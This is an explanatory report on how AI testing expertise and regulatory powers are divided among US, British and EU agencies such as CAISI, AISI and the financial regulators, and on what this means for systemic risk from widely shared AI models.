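# How AI expertise is scattered across government agencies, and what this does to the understanding of systemic risk

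## What do "AI expertise", "fragmentation" and "systemic risk" mean here?

Governments divide responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) among many bodies. Some units test the most capable models, security agencies study how attackers might use them, and the regulators of finance, medicines, energy or communications oversee AI in their own fields. All need some technical AI expertise, which is the ability to test, inspect and judge AI systems at first hand, but few have much of it. The difficulty grows when a risk crosses from one body's field into another's, because many organisations may rely on the same AI model while answering to different regulators.

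In April 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published a survey of 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI vendors and 130 central banks and financial authorities. According to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), 69 per cent of all respondents and 76 per cent of industry respondents relied on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI sells several models, so these respondents may not all rely on the same one, but a failure at the company could affect all of its models.

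In Britain, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, can by law designate a company as a critical third party, meaning a supplier whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. Three regulators then jointly oversee the services that the company provides to finance: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (which polices how firms treat their customers). *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) names all nine companies on the list as of 17 November 2026. The list includes Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle for their cloud services, but not OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. The cloud companies also sell access to AI models, but the oversight covers only particular services to finance. Three regulators therefore oversee banks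 that rely on the same AI supplier, but the regime does not give any of them the task of examining that supplier's models. The House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said that the government may need to add specific AI firms later, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

Now suppose that a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes, and an electricity company uses it to plan repairs. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, has warned that an outage at one large AI provider could hit banks and other sectors at the same time, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI*. The financial regulators would look into the bank's trouble, a health regulator into the hospital's and an energy regulator into the electricity company's, but somebody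 would still have to examine the model that all three organisations use.

### What an agency needs in order to judge an AI system

Technical AI expertise has four parts: skilled people, access to models, computing power and data. An agency can have any one of them and lack the rest.

The US Department of Transportation was responsible for investigating reports that Toyota cars were accelerating unintentionally because of their control systems, but it needed help from NASA, a separate agency with people who could analyse the technology. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, an early essay on how governments should handle AI, Brundage and Bryson (2016) took the episode as a telling sign of how ill-equipped government was.

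Even skilled staff cannot test a model without access to it. An ordinary paid account is enough for some tests, but others require a version without safety filters or access to the developer's internal records, which only the developer can provide. Some models are not on general sale. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public while regulators in many countries were asking banks whether their older systems could withstand models of that kind. Regulators without a special arrangement could not test Mythos.

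Testing also takes computing power. Evaluators put a model through thousands of tasks, often more than once, because the same question can produce different answers. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2023), an analysis of the European Union's then unfinished AI law, cost and access to data were the two obstacles that came up in HELM, a project to score language models on seven measures from accuracy to toxicity. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ask for adequate computer systems and staff for financial supervisors. Hiring a team may take an agency a year, even if it has the money to rent computing power in an afternoon.

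The last part, data, means knowing who uses which model, for what, and what has gone wrong. Only 24 per cent of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. Testing a model cannot replace these records. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed during the same morning. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to affected "compute partners". According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause. To find out whether there was one, an official would need to know whose models run on whose machines, which testing the models would not reveal.

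An agency can have some parts of AI expertise and lack others. A testing unit can have engineers, machines and an agreement with a developer but not know which hospitals use the model. A bank supervisor can order every bank to list its AI suppliers but have no staff who could test the suppliers' systems. An agency's own use of AI is also a poor measure of its expertise, because drafting letters with a chatbot does not teach a supervisor how to inspect one. The Cambridge survey's finding that only two in ten regulators reported "advanced AI adoption" is therefore weak evidence about their expertise.

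### Scattered expertise and scarce expertise

Brundage and Bryson saw two separate weaknesses in the US government: "dispersion of expertise across many agencies" and too few experts in total, even counting all agencies together. Their distinction is still the most useful one on this subject, and this report refines it slightly. Expertise is fragmented when it is spread across many agencies that do not routinely combine what they know, and scarce when the government as a whole has too little of it.

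A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a proper examination of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes a team of twelve, and a government has thirty specialists, three in each of ten agencies. That is enough for two teams, but no agency can form one alone. The agencies could solve this by lending each other staff. If the government instead hired thirty more people and shared them out evenly, each agency would have six, which is still too few. A government with only eight specialists in total would have to hire more, because even pooling them all wouldn't make a full team.

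AI specialists are not fully interchangeable. Someone who knows how banks model credit risk may be little help with a diagnostic tool for hospitals, so a government can have many specialists but too few of the kind it needs.

Brundage and Bryson proposed a different remedy for each problem. They wanted an agency to coordinate AI policy across the dispersed experts, along the lines of a robotics commission that the legal scholar Ryan Calo had suggested. To address scarcity, they proposed changes to hiring rules and pay, because salaries in industry far exceeded those in government. Their precedent was ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, which is allowed by law to hire quickly and at competitive salaries. They thought the shortage might be the harder problem to fix. Neither remedy replaces the other, because a coordinating agency does not by itself raise salaries, and well-paid experts in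 separate departments may still not communicate.

They also called some dispersion "inevitable and desirable". Many agencies deal with AI in their daily work, and if a government gathered all its experts in one place, the other agencies would have none. Dispersion therefore becomes fragmentation only when agencies don't share what they know.

Seen this way, the Toyota case is weaker evidence of a general shortage than Brundage and Bryson suggest. The transport department was short of the right people, but the US government had them at NASA, which helped. The case shows dispersed expertise with a working link between two agencies, but it is little evidence of how much expertise the government had in total.

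European officials have recently complained of something closer to scarcity than fragmentation, which merging a few offices would not fix. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board pointed out that the world's leading AI companies are concentrated outside the EU and called on the Union to expand its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy", according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

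### Three meanings of systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" has long been used in finance. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, wrote a definition for the G20 finance ministers, as Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* reported. IADI, the deposit insurers' association, reprints the full wording in *Systemic Risk*. Under this definition, damage to all or part of the financial system must disrupt financial services, and the disruption must be able to seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production of goods and services outside finance. A small bank can fail without meeting either condition.

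Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk to five sources. Two mostly concern balance sheets: heavy borrowing, and the mismatch between deposits customers can withdraw today and loans banks cannot quickly sell. The other three also apply to AI with little change.

- **Interconnectedness.** Institutions may form a chain, in which each failure damages the next in line, or a hub with spokes, in which everyone depends on one large institution in the middle.
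- **Common exposure.** Many institutions face the same hazard, whether or not they have any dealings with one another.
- **Lack of substitutes.** Few suppliers provide a critical service. When the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update in July 2024, millions of Windows computers went down and staff had to repair each one by hand.

A widely used AI model can be at once a hub, a common exposure and a service without a ready substitute. A flaw in it or a corrupt update could make many banks fail together. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that traditional stress tests capture this badly because they work from tables of what banks owe each other, and two banks that owe each other nothing can still use the same model. Research that the European Central Bank published in November 2026 found that one AI technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use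 it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

EU law defines systemic risk more narrowly. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use those products.

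The lawmakers added this category late, after the arrival of ChatGPT had unsettled their draft. In the political agreement of December 2023, they presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but they allowed developers to contest the label. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the result is a legal category standing in for what nobody yet knows about these models. A model either poses systemic risk or does not, and the companies that build the models are left to define much of what the risk consists of. Carey objects that the concept is too uncertain to tell a company in advance how the law will treat it, but does not conclude that the EU should leave such models unregulated.

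In its broad meaning, systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through many connected parts of an economy or society, or hits many of them at once. Carey finds an earlier version of this meaning in a 2003 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covered critical systems such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications.

Suppose the model shared by the bank, the hospital and the electricity company goes down for two days. In the financial sense, this is a systemic risk only if it disrupts financial services badly enough to hurt the wider economy, and the hospital's troubles do not count on their own. Whether it counts under the AI Act is debatable. Any model can go offline, however weak, so an outage is hard to describe as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, although the negotiators mentioned disruption of whole sectors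 in the accompanying text. A small, old model used in every hospital in Europe would probably fall outside the Act's definition. In the broad sense, the outage counts without further conditions.

Of the three meanings, only the broad one fits a risk that crosses between agencies, so from here on "systemic risk" without a qualifier has that meaning. Almost any large misfortune can be called systemic in this sense, so each use of the term should specify what the organisations share and how a failure would spread between them. Often they have a shared dependency, such as the same model, provider or infrastructure, and one fault can hit many of them at once. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, was addressing this risk in August 2026 when he told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at many firms (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier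 AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

### Who regulates, and who only tests

Most regulation is organised by sector. A financial regulator deals with AI in banks and a medicines regulator with AI in drug development, each under its own laws. Cecchetti and colleagues say this is because rules have to bind legal entities, so authorities organise themselves around particular markets and kinds of business. Sector regulators have the advantage of understanding how the same error has different consequences in a loan decision and in a diagnosis. But their authority is limited to their sector. AI developers are not financial institutions, and Cecchetti and colleagues accept that regulating them is outside the powers of the EU authorities responsible for financial stability.

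A sector's regulators can extend that limit by also overseeing the sector's suppliers. The British regime for critical third parties does this, and the EU has a similar one under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, with 19 designated providers by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). But the British regulators can oversee only a cloud company's services to finance, not what the same company sells to hospitals.

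Cross-sector regulation covers a technology wherever people use it. One example is the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, supervised by the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. This approach lets regulators examine the model itself, but they know less about how people use it and can miss problems that a hospital regulator would spot. According to Carey, the Act recognises systemic risk in models but deals with it much less well in the finished systems that companies build from them, unless a system falls into one of the Act's listed high-risk categories.

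Testing an AI system and compelling a company to change it are also separate abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's unit for testing frontier models, is skilled at finding out what a model can do. The three financial regulators have legal powers to gather information from a critical third party, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. If a tester without such powers finds a dangerous flaw, it has to persuade somebody else to act. A regulator with no testers can demand documents about a model but may be unable to tell whether they are true. The EU's negotiators tried to combine the two abilities in the AI Office, making it responsible for enforcing the rules for the most advanced models and for helping to develop ways to test them, with a panel of independent scientists to advise it.

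## Who in the US government understands AI?

US officials who test frontier models mostly work in different agencies from those who can order companies to change their products. The best-placed testers are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no regulatory powers. Regulators of banks, medicines and financial markets have strong powers in their own fields but do not appear to have CAISI's access to models.

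CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but most documents about it use the older name. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that other bodies have changed their names too, because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

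### CAISI's access, money and staff

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST (2026) described the terms in a briefing for its advisory committee. CAISI can examine models before and after release, and developers waive their usual conditions of use so that CAISI staff can try to break the safeguards. Agreements with universities and research groups also give CAISI private test questions and some data on how AI is spreading. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

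A developer can refuse to sign, and one that signs does not have to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but points out that no federal agency or AI company is legally required to listen to it. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model, as it did with Anthropic's in 2026, but CAISI cannot.

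Published figures for CAISI's budget differ, mainly because some include a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government computing projects. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million. The loan period ended with fiscal year 2026 on 30 September, so $10 million is now the better figure.

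Comparisons with Britain's AISI differ for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two reports imply roughly the same British budget and differ only in whether they count the American loan.

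NIST gives no separate headcount for CAISI, but other sources suggest it has about 30 staff. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI at roughly 100 employees. CAISI's $10 million budget is consistent with that estimate. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so CAISI could pay for 28 people if it bought no computing power.

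NIST as a whole does not have many more AI staff. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million and the equivalent of 82 full-time staff for all of the institute's AI work in 2026, including CAISI's, compared with 121 staff for quantum technology and 140 for biotechnology. NIST asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million in 2027. *NIST Budget Update*, a later briefing by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the 2027 figure as $28 million. IFP, a think tank campaigning for more money, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work the administration has given it, and $26 million to do a reduced version. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the current appropriation.

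CAISI has so few people that it relies on outside organisations for some of its tests. It produced DualChem, a test of how models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, in partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. The government chose the subject, and Scale wrote 600 questions with the help of experts and tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models got about half the questions right, and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company contributed skill in building tests and the government contributed knowledge of the risks. The partners announced their agreement in February 2025 and published this first test in October 2026.

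Transformer also notes that the documents published with recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only weak evidence that CAISI's staff are less skilled, because CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence.

### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, the main formal link between federal agencies that test AI. The founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

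- the Pentagon, through its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA);
- ten national laboratories, along with the Energy Department, which owns them;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its parent department, Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health, which carry out and fund medical research.

TRAINS members contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together and hold joint exercises in which they attack models to find weaknesses. Evaluators from other agencies can also join CAISI's own testing. TRAINS therefore keeps some of the government's dispersed expertise from being fragmented.

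It does so mainly for national security. The founding list includes no financial, medicines or consumer regulator, and neither does the list in NIST's briefing of March 2026. By May the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, so a regulator may have joined since, but NIST does not name the newer members. NIST also says the findings are meant for partners in the "national security community". The taskforce covers critical infrastructure, and it might well study how an attacker could use AI against the power grid. It seems less likely to study a model that makes the same lending mistake at fifty banks.

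CAISI has links with civilian agencies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it began working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. NIST and the White House science office also arranged meetings about AI in health care and finance, but these were about what stops organisations from adopting it.

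### Security agencies and national laboratories

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's military and classified systems. Its AI security centre and CAISI jointly published advice in October 2026 on how to prepare for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). The agency had planned to start reorganising that month around five centres, one of them for AI, according to *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its budget and staff size are secret. It can set security requirements for the systems it protects, but it does not regulate AI companies. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked for permission for the NSA and CAISI to keep working together, so their cooperation may depend on the administration's goodwill.

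The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers and scientists who understand nuclear weapons. Ten of the laboratories belong to TRAINS, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL 2024). Their scientists' specialized knowledge is a good example of the dispersion that Brundage and Bryson called desirable. CAISI needs someone who knows how weapons work to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build one. IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with the Energy Department or Homeland Security. Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, so most of the scientists are not civil servants and do not appear in counts of the federal workforce. The laboratories have no authority over AI developers.

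CISA helps the companies that run power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure defend themselves against cyberattacks. It can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies but can usually only advise private companies. CISA was a founding member of the TRAINS taskforce, but according to IFP it still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after the model's release, so membership does not guarantee access to a particular model. The administration has also proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by about $700 million, a cut that a senior Democrat attacked in Government Executive (2026). It has left the agency out of its new AI task force as well (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

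The Pentagon spends far more on AI than any of the testers. In July 2026 it gave the consultancy Accenture an $821 million order for work on its main data platform, according to ExecutiveGov. That is about 80 times CAISI's annual appropriation, but the money is for running a data system, so it is little guide to how many people at the Pentagon could examine a frontier model.

### Regulators and state attorneys general

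The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in most of the economy. In 2023 it set up an Office of Technology to give its lawyers technical help. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel AI developers to hand over information. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about chatbots that people use as companions. But the FTC's main statute exempts banks, so it cannot use the same powers to investigate how a bank uses OpenAI's models.

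Examiners from the bank supervisors, chiefly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, can inspect a bank's AI systems. The Bank Service Company Act also lets them inspect some of the services that outside companies perform for banks. Congress passed the original version in 1962 with bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind, and it is uncertain how far the Act would let examiners inspect the workings of a general-purpose model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can likewise demand records from brokers and investment advisers, but it does not supervise an AI developer merely because those firms use the developer's model.

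The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has unusually strong power because companies generally need its permission before they can sell AI software as a medical device. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so the FDA may never review a general-purpose model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' notes.

Federal employment statistics do not show how many people at these agencies could test a model themselves. The statistics cover data scientists and economists, many of whom analyse markets or clinical trials and have never tried to get past a language model's safeguards.

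State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can investigate and sue companies under state consumer-protection laws. A few have technical staff. New York's office, for example, employs data scientists who work with its lawyers on investigations. An office without such staff can hire an expert for a case, but it loses that expertise when the case ends. Attorneys general often investigate large companies jointly, so a small state can benefit from a larger one's specialists. The published lists of TRAINS members include no state office.

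### Figures on AI use and AI jobs

The broadest set of figures on AI in the federal government covers its use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) drew on the lists of AI uses that agencies reported from 2023 to 2025, federal job advertisements, official memoranda, public comments, and interviews with 11 current and former employees of eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023.

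| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses per agency | Share of all uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 13 | 211 | 76% |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 48 | 22% |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 5 | 2% |

Five agencies accounted for 52.5 per cent of the uses in 2025: Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice. The top five in 2023, not all of them the same agencies, accounted for 65.5 per cent. Although the top five's share fell, the share of large agencies as a group rose from 69 per cent of all uses in 2024 to 76 per cent in 2025.

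An agency's use of AI is only a rough proxy for its ability to oversee AI. Many agencies buy their systems, and contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed uses for which agencies said who did the development. An agency could run hundreds of such systems without employing anyone able to test them. The Pentagon and some intelligence agencies do not have to report their uses, and other agencies may leave out national-security and research uses, so the bodies with the most expertise barely appear in the data. Agencies also disagree about what to count, and some listed ordinary statistical programming languages.

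The lists contain some more direct evidence about oversight. Two offices in the Justice Department reported what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. One classed it as "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards, and the other did not. Across the government, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. The agencies may still have done the checks, but without that information other agencies could not learn from them.

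Job advertisements come closer to measuring expertise. From January 2016 to March 2026 the government advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and Brookings found that just under 3 per cent of them, a little over 1,600, explicitly asked for AI skills. The share rose from nothing in 2016 to around 8 per cent in 2024. The author collected 165,000 advertisements in seven occupations and filtered them with keywords that a language model drafted and the author revised. This method misses jobs that involve AI but don't mention it in the advertisement, and employees who learned about AI after they were hired. It also counts advertisements that may not have led to a hire. Even so, 3 per cent is a small share, and it fits the complaints of the technologists the author interviewed.

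### Why expertise is scarce and unevenly spread

Congress creates agencies under separate statutes and funds them separately. A department with tens of thousands of employees can employ a team of AI specialists, but a small regulator that needs to test a model twice a year can hardly justify one. Agencies can buy work from each other or lend each other staff, but IFP considers such arrangements too piecemeal to build up even a small CAISI.

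Pay is the usual explanation for the overall shortage. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST's budget submission lists salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for most of the new specialists it wants for CAISI. These salaries are high by government standards, and the technologists interviewed for the Brookings study complained more about the lack of promotion than about pay. Those who reached the top of the technical grades could move sideways to another agency or leave the government.

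The Energy Department's recent experience suggests that pay is not always the obstacle to hiring. Its technology office had hoped to recruit ten developers through Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into government for two years, but its budget limited it to two. It sought a software engineer and a data scientist, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. More than 100 people applied for the first job and about 175 for the second. The office then had to wait for a certified specialist to approve the job description. Budget and time limited hiring here more than the supply of applicants did. However, these were ordinary technical posts, and applicants who can evaluate a frontier model are probably much rarer.

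NIST's accounts suggest a similar problem. In 2025 it had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million, and it had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. NIST does not explain the gaps, and it could carry unspent money into the next year. Still, more funding would have added testers in 2025 only if NIST could have hired them. Its 2027 plan allows for a delay in hiring, with 34 new posts expected to provide the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year.

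Agencies have tried to get round slow hiring with faster procedures, which they used for about a third of AI jobs and 17 per cent of other technical jobs. They have also used fixed-term posts, such as those in Tech Force, which is to have 1,000 members. Its partner companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can nominate their own employees and have promised to consider members for jobs afterwards. This gives agencies people with recent industry experience, but the Brookings study warns of conflicts of interest and calls for permanent staff to work alongside the temporary members, so that the government keeps what those members learn after they leave.

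The 2025 cuts probably hit recent recruits hard. The Biden administration had expected to hire about 250 AI and technology specialists by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. New federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which lasts as long as three years in some agencies. At least a quarter of the AI jobs that Brookings counted since 2016 were advertised from 2024 onwards, so many of the people who filled those jobs would still have been on probation when the cuts began. Nobody has established how many of them were dismissed. The government also closed 18F, a team of technologists that built software for other agencies, and people left the US Digital Service, which did similar work.

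Each departure affects a small team more than a large one. ABC News reports that CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent director. In October 2026, the White House was planning to take three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If CAISI has about 30 people, those three would be a tenth of its staff.

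## Who in British and European government understands AI?

Britain, like the United States, keeps its best testers of AI models apart from the officials who can give companies orders. The testers work at AISI, which has no regulatory powers. At least 13 regulators have powers over some use of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none is dedicated to AI. The EU has combined testing and enforcement in the AI Office, though mainly for general-purpose models. Authorities in the 27 member states oversee most systems companies build with those models.

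British ministers chose their arrangement deliberately. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, explained why in a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use because AI has so many applications. The communications regulator therefore handles AI on social media, and the financial regulators handle AI in banks.

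### AISI's money, staff and access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after their release, looks for ways to make them safer and briefs officials on what it finds. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff plus policy and operations teams, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. AISI therefore has three of the four parts of technical expertise, which are skilled people, models and computing power. It has more trouble getting the fourth, data on who uses the models. It studies how critical sectors are adopting AI, but it cannot order a bank or a hospital to list its suppliers.

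Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025. This is probably a total for several years, since it would last between three and four years at £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, but does not give a period for the money. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's funding from £66 million to about £106 million a year.

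The same Budget also funded new bodies that will need AI specialists, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and a £70 million centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also mentions a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The extra money should make expertise less scarce, but expertise could also become more fragmented if these bodies don't readily share staff and findings with AISI and one another.

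AISI has close links with the security services and the centre of government. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. AISI's former parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

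AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements, as CAISI does. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A month later President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes Narayan as saying that Britain had since worked with the White House to keep its access. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that AISI is again getting major American models before their release. But no British law would have entitled AISI to those models if the companies had kept withholding them. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three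 amendments to a cybersecurity bill now before Parliament, all on statutory powers for AISI.

The government is also considering ways to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported, which would give officials more data. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that the duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services, not on AI companies. A hospital can report that a tool failed, but it may not know whether the tool itself or the underlying model was at fault.

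### What regulators told Parliament

Evidence that three regulators gave to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 suggests that AI expertise is spread very unevenly, even among regulators with broad duties. The three were Ofcom, which regulates communications, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain. Their evidence appears in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

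Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that Ofcom employed around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, though the two groups may overlap. Sixty AI specialists is more than half the minimum number of technical staff that AISI reports. Breeze said that Ofcom had the resources to keep up with a fast-changing technology, but its AI experts have a lot to cover, because Ofcom estimates that about 150,000 services fall under its online safety rules alone.

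The EHRC is in a much weaker position. AISI's annual budget is almost four times what the EHRC has for all its work. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, though it expected a small increase for the coming financial year. She described the freeze as a 35 per cent cut over ten years. Meanwhile, the commission had taken on extra work, such as reporting on the gender pay gap.

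The EHRC can already demand the data behind an AI system that appears to discriminate, but it lacks the capacity to do this often, and more powers were not Stephenson's main request. The commission paid for a case brought by an Uber Eats driver who was locked out of his work when the company's facial-recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising black faces and that the driver could not have afforded to go to court alone.

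Stephenson also gave an example from social security, which she called one of the less well regulated areas. The tax authority, HMRC, had tried to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had returned across the land border from the Republic of Ireland into Northern Ireland, which left no record, and others had never taken their flight. Somebody who understood both the data and the benefit rules might have caught this early. The EHRC would like to do more such work with other regulators if it had the money.

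The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its 2025 spending review. Stephenson said nobody had held that discussion with the EHRC. Nineteen days after the hearing, Narayan again told Parliament that the government had committed to boosting regulators' capabilities.

Of the three witnesses, only Stephenson described a serious shortage. Ofcom said that it could cope, and the ICO's William Malcolm said that the ICO could always do more with more but worked within its budget. Regulators have an interest in telling Parliament that they need more money, so these differences make the evidence more believable. They also point to uneven expertise as much as to a general lack of it. However, the EHRC's frozen budget does not show how many AI specialists it employs.

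None of the three can approve or block an AI product before its release. The ICO comes closest, because organisations must consult it about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto. It is also gaining powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act to compel witnesses and to require technical reports, written by outside experts at the company's expense. The power to require reports could help the ICO a great deal, because it has few testers of its own.

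The ICO's authority covers the whole economy, including the training of models on personal data. Malcolm accepted that wider questions about regulating the models themselves remained open. Ofcom regulates how services in its sectors use AI but has no powers over the developers further up the supply chain. Breeze said this made Ofcom's cooperation with AISI very useful, especially with the unit that studies harms to society. The regulators also talk to AISI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which links Ofcom and the ICO with the competition and financial conduct regulators. Malcolm and Breeze described regular conversations and joint work, but no right to demand a test from AISI or to see all of its results.

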